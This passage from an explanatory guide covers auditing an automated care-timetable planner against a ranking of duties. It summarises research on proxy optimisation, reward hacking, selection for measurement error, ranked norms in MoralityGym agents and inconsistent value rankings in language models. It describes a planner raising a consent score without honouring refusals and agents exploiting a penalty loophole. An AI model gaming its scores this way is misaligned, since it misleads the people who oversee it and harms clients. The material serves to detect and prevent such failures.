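- The system maximises a fixed proxy for her utility. The proxy is continuous, rises with each of *J* attributes and ignores the rest, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the system settles on a state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy value, so it would not have settled.

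Debreu's theorem implies that a strict ranking of continuous scores has no continuous proxy, but the same argument works for the lexicographic rule. If lowering an omitted attribute allows a gain on any listed duty while the other listed duties stay the same, the rule ranks the new plan higher.

Reaching the minimum may do little harm, but a further theorem gives a condition for serious harm. For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. If this condition holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. If the condition doesn't hold, some incomplete proxies can be optimised without this happening. For example,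 suppose utility is the sum of two attributes, and the only limit is that the sum can't exceed 10. Moving resources from one to the other then never lowers utility, however long it continues.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can go below zero, optimisation passes through these stages:

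| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, so an early review would probably call the system a success. (The example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, because pushing an attribute below zero makes its square larger and frees no resources. Utility therefore stops falling at 14.1.)

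The assumptions fit a home-care agency only loosely. Contracts and working hours stop most things from falling very far, and the planner can't trade everything for everything else in a daily timetable. One concern in the published NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. But the simpler result, that an optimiser uses up whatever its objective ignores, holds whenever the planner can trade something the objective ignores for something it counts. The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go, so the agency should set minimums even for things it has not ranked, such as the length of a visit.

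Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the system to keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains, although it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy. If the system wastes no resources and the proxy covers the attributes that matter most to people at the time, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility, but people have to choose the attributes again before the system has moved too far. If the system might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The agency could combine both remedies by limiting how much the timetable may change each week and reviewing the list of duties every month.

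A duty may be missing if something nobody scores gets steadily worse while every score stays good. The agency should therefore record a few unscored facts from before the planner's first day, such as the average length of a visit and how many different carers each client sees. A duty may also be missing if a coordinator rejects a plan for a reason that none of the scores reflects.

### Scores that the planner can raise without meeting the duty

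Suppose the consent score falls each time a client is visited by a carer she has refused. The planner can then reach the maximum score by always sending carers she has never met, because she has had no chance to refuse them.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most examples in earlier work are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They argue that this will not hold for much more capable systems. Under conditions they consider natural, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, including one learned from people's choices, leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

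A ranking of five duties supplies very little information, since seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify it. The definitions of the scores add much more, but they also leave gaps. Marklund and colleagues' result concerns systems far more capable than a timetable planner. They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, which gives the agency a reason to restrict what the planner can do. For example, the agency might let the planner reassign carers but not edit the records of clients' refusals.

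Reward hacking appears as a gap between the score for a duty and an independent measure of that duty. The agency could phone 20 clients a month and ask whether they were happy with who came. If the consent score rises while their answers stay the same or get worse, the planner has probably found a way to raise the score without better fulfilling the duty. The agency has to keep the independent measure out of the planner's objective, or the planner may learn to exploit it too.

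### Cases outside the range of the questions

A coordinator may have answered only questions in which a plan ignored one client's refusal, and always chosen the safer plan. The planner then finds a timetable that is one point safer but ignores 40 refusals. Ignoring one refusal and ignoring 40 might both get a consent score of 0, so the planner would treat them alike, although nobody asked the coordinator about ignoring 40.

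The scores can hide this failure, so the agency should look for it in the raw facts behind them, such as minutes late or refusals ignored. For each fact, it can store the smallest and largest values that appeared in the questions, then count how often the planner's chosen plans fall outside that range. It can do the same for the differences between each chosen plan and its closest rivals, because a plan with ordinary values can still involve a much larger trade than any the coordinator considered. If many chosen plans fall outside these ranges, the agency should ask her about some of them before relying on the ranking for such plans.

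### How a search selects for measurement error

A planner can also fail with a complete list, unmanipulated scores and familiar cases, because its scores are estimates. Suppose it compares 100 equally safe plans. It measures safety on a continuous scale from 0 to 3, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.1. Optimising in sequence picks the plan with the highest measured safety, which is the one with the largest upward error because the plans are equally safe.

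The size of that error follows from the normal distribution. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one error is below *x* standard errors, the chance that all 100 are below it is Φ(*x*)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when *x* is about 2.46, and the average of the largest error is slightly higher, at 2.51. The chosen plan therefore looks about 0.25 points safer than it is. A wider search makes this worse:

| Equally safe plans compared | How much safer the chosen plan looks than it is, on average |
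|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |

The chosen plan is no less safe than the others in this example, but the lower duties did not affect the choice, because the measured scores almost never tie. The agency believes that it is putting safety first, but the planner is in effect picking at random. If one of the 100 plans respects every refusal, the planner has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it.

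Slack repairs this by keeping every plan whose measured safety is close to the best:

| Slack on safety | Plans that reach the comparison on consent, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 99 |

With a slack of 0.5, the planner chooses among nearly all the plans by consent, and no safety is lost because they are equally safe. Safety can be lost if the agency adds a plan that beats all the others on consent but is less safe. The best measured safety score is about 0.25 too high, so the cut-off is about 0.25 below the true safety of the original 100 plans. If the new plan is truly 0.2 points less safe than those plans, it passes the cut-off about two times in three, and the planner then chooses it. It passes about one time in three if it is 0.3 points less safe, and about one time in twelve if it is 0.4 points less safe.

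The loss can be greater when there are few plans to compare. With only two, the best measured score is barely inflated, and a plan that is half a point less safe passes about half the time. A slack that does little damage when the system compares many plans may therefore be too large when it compares only a few.

The agency needs less slack when its scores are more accurate. If it averages four independent estimates for each plan, the standard error falls to 0.05, and a slack of 0.25 keeps as many plans as 0.5 did before. The agency can also score each chosen plan again, using data that played no part in the choice. If the new safety scores are about 0.25 lower on average, the planner has been favouring plans whose safety was overestimated.

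### Agents trained on ranked norms

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how closely trained agents keep to a ranking. They built 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it or pushes a bystander into its path. The agent moves around a grid and earns 100 points for reaching a goal. On the way it can pull levers that redirect trolleys, push people, animals or robots, and in some worlds sacrifice itself.

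Rosen and colleagues judged the agents by four rankings of norms, which they call morality chains:

| Chain | Norms, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Utility | Minimise the number of humans harmed, then animals, then robots |
| Utility with agent harm | The same, with avoiding harm to the agent itself placed between animals and robots |
| Dual process | Avoid personally harming a human, then minimise the number of humans harmed; the same pair of norms for animals, then for robots |
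| Dual process with agent harm | The same, with avoiding harm to the agent itself placed just above minimising the number of robots harmed |

An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm. The overall score is a weighted average of these, and the weights differ enough that a difference of 0.01 on one norm outweighs any differences on the norms ranked below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

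The study reports scores for five agents in 14 combinations of chain and scenario. The averages and comparisons below are calculated from those scores.

| How the agent chose or learned its actions | Average score | Combinations in which it scored below random |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.45 | |
| Trained on the task reward alone (PPO) | 0.23 | 12 of 14 |
| Task reward with a self-adjusting penalty for breaking norms (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.25 | 13 of 14 |
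| Task reward under a limit on broken norms (CPO) | 0.74 | 2 of 14 |
| Task reward minus 50 times the cost of broken norms (PPO Shaped) | 0.91 | None |

Agents trained only for the task usually kept to the ranking less well than an agent that moved at random. In one scenario that allowed self-sacrifice, the random agent scored 0.955 and the agent trained for the task 0.192. Random moves probably rarely push anyone onto the track. This fits Marklund and colleagues' argument that simple or random behaviour is safe and that the danger comes from competence.

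The poor result for the self-adjusting penalty is harder to interpret. Rosen and colleagues repeated each training run only three times and used largely default settings, so better tuning might help. But the result still shows that an agency can't assume a method works just because its designers call it safe.

Rosen and colleagues don't report how often each agent broke the order, and this can't be worked out from the scores. A score below 1 needn't mean a breach. In their worked example, the score for minimising harm falls by one fifth for each death, so an agent that lets one person die to save five gets 0.8, even if no agent could have done better. A high score doesn't rule out a breach either, because the highest relevant norm accounts for at least 99 per cent of the total. An agent could meet that norm perfectly, ignore the order of all the others and still score 0.99. The scores for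 individual norms are more informative, and they show that CPO and PPO Shaped did well on the highest norms, often by sacrificing lower ones. A ranking requires that sacrifice only when the norms conflict.

The training signal also had a loophole, because it penalised the agent only the first time it broke a given norm, such as "do not push", in each run. After pushing one person, the agent could push another without further penalty under that norm, although any additional harm might be penalised under a different one.

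The agents that learned from the norms received a single numerical penalty for breaking them, weighted by priority. None of the agents optimised in sequence or filtered its actions by rank, so the results don't show whether those methods would do better. Rosen and colleagues mention lexicographic reinforcement learning as a principled alternative that few people have benchmarked.

### Value priorities in language models

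An agency might use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose between plans or explain them. It would then need to check whether the model follows the ranking in actual cases, because its behaviour may be quite different from its answers to questions about the ranking.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 language models. Each model's stated ranking came from its choices between two values in the abstract, and its revealed ranking came from its choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The paper measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

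The result depended heavily on which answers the models could give:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Could also answer "equal" or "depends" | Forced choice | Much higher; for one Llama model it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Could also answer "equal" or "depends" | Could also answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

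The improvement in the second row makes sense, because a model that has to choose between creativity and privacy in the abstract may answer almost arbitrarily. If it can decline, the ranking depends only on its clearer preferences. Models declined between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract questions by giving a neutral answer.

The drop in the third row is weaker evidence of a mismatch. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so a model that takes a side in only 2 per cent of the dilemmas leaves just 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. The correlation could be close to zero because there is so little data. They conclude that many models have no clean order of values in concrete cases. This is plausible, but the correlation can't show whether a model has no order or takes sides too rarely for one to be visible.

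They also tried putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. This helped a few models slightly and made many others less consistent with their own ranking. An agency therefore can't rely on writing "safety, then consent, then punctuality" in the instructions. But a list of three duties may be easier to follow than one of 16. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six.

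Models' priorities also change between abstract questions and concrete conflicts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, using the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire about values and then answered 1,440 questions about conflicts between two values. Another language model rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer reflected a value.

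| Value | Average change from the questionnaire to the conflicts | Models that moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (towards people one knows) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

These changes are relative to the model's other values. Part of each change may come from the method, because a questionnaire and a set of rated answers measure values differently. The conflicts also cover only 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values. No conflict sets security against benevolence, for example, so any order between those two is based on the ratings rather than a direct choice.

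Pressure changed the priorities again. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that delay would cause systemic failure and that they could not compromise, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, while tradition fell in nine. Roles also had a large effect. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when arguing for it, less when neutral and least when arguing against it. When the researchers instructed two of the models to treat one value as supreme, that value always came first, even if it had previously come last.

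This last result seems to contradict the failure of system prompts in the study by Mahajan and colleagues, but following one supreme value is much easier than following an order of 16 values. The result may also be a poor guide to a ranking of duties, where the difficulty is knowing when a lower duty should decide. And if a role can change the order this easily, a message from a manager that a day's visits are urgent might also change it.

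Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from people asking for advice on Reddit and made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each choose between two options. GPT-4o had labelled every option with the main value behind it. All three models chose options labelled "benevolence and connection" least often, and preferred those labelled "exploration and growth". About 7.5 per cent of choices changed when the options appeared in the opposite order.

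This probably does not show a general priority of growth over care, because the dilemmas do not hold everything else equal. People often ask strangers about a relationship because it has gone badly, so staying may be the worse option for reasons unrelated to how much connection matters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one option can involve several values and that forced choices from three models may not generalise.

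Models can give different answers even to two kinds of abstract question. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked a group of older models to pick the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI. The models usually picked fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. But when they rated how important such values were in particular applications, they put performance first. Their stated values also matched poorly with how they prioritised software requirements.

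All these studies measure how often a model's written answers favour one value over another in a particular format. They don't test whether a priority is strict or just heavily weighted. The models also aren't maximising a task objective or searching through hundreds of plans. So an agency has to test its own model on its own ranking, with the task included.

### An audit procedure

The audit should test the whole planner, including the part that generates plans. A test that shows it only two plans at a time would check the comparison rule but miss selection for error. Before the audit starts, the agency should write down the ranking, the slack on each duty and what counts as a breach. A suitable definition of a breach is avoidably giving up more than the permitted slack on a higher duty.

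1. Test every adjacent pair in the ranking. For safety and consent, add a plan that is slightly safer and another that is much better on consent, punctuality and visits. Improving everything below safety at once also checks whether steep weights are steep enough. Do the same for consent and punctuality.
2. Test large task gains. Set one point of the lowest duty against 5 extra visits, then 50, then 500. The larger numbers may be unrealistic today, but they show whether the task objective has an effective limit.
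3. Ask stakeholders for fresh cases. Clients, carers and coordinators each describe situations that worry them and say what the planner should do, before they see its choice. The developers must not see these cases in advance.
4. Score the chosen plans again with independent data, and compare the raw facts with the range of the original questions.
5. For each disagreement or breach, find out whether the cause is a missing duty, a misleading score, an unfamiliar case, measurement error or a fault in the program.

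The stakeholders' cases are essential because an auditor who builds every case from the existing scores can't discover that a duty is missing. Stakeholders may disagree with one another, and their answers will vary somewhat from day to day, so people should discuss a single disagreement before anyone changes the ranking.

If a language model makes the choices, the auditor should also swap the order of the plans, add urgent messages from managers, and run the cases with and without the option to refer the decision to a coordinator. A model that keeps to the ranking when it has to choose may refer nearly every decision once it has the option.

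The number of trials limits what a clean result can establish. If the planner breaches the ranking with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no breach in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the auditor finds no breach in 300 trials, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is below about 1 per cent. A single breach would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. For a planner that makes one timetable a day, a rate of 1 per cent means three or four breaches a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, at the same confidence level, takes about 3,000 trials without a breach.

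The trials must also be independent. A planner with no random element produces the same answer each time it is run on the same case, so 300 repetitions count as one trial. Changing only the clients' names adds almost no information. If the 300 trials are split evenly among three kinds of conflict, the limit for each kind is about 3 per cent, because only 100 trials test that kind.

Finally, the limit applies only to cases like those tested. The auditor should draw the 300 trials at random from a population that the agency can describe, such as last winter's working days with a conflict inserted into each. Cases picked for their difficulty help to find faults, but they don't support a percentage for ordinary days. The limit also doesn't carry over to a new region, a flu epidemic or an updated planner that searches ten times as many plans, so the agency has to start counting again from zero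 after a change like that.
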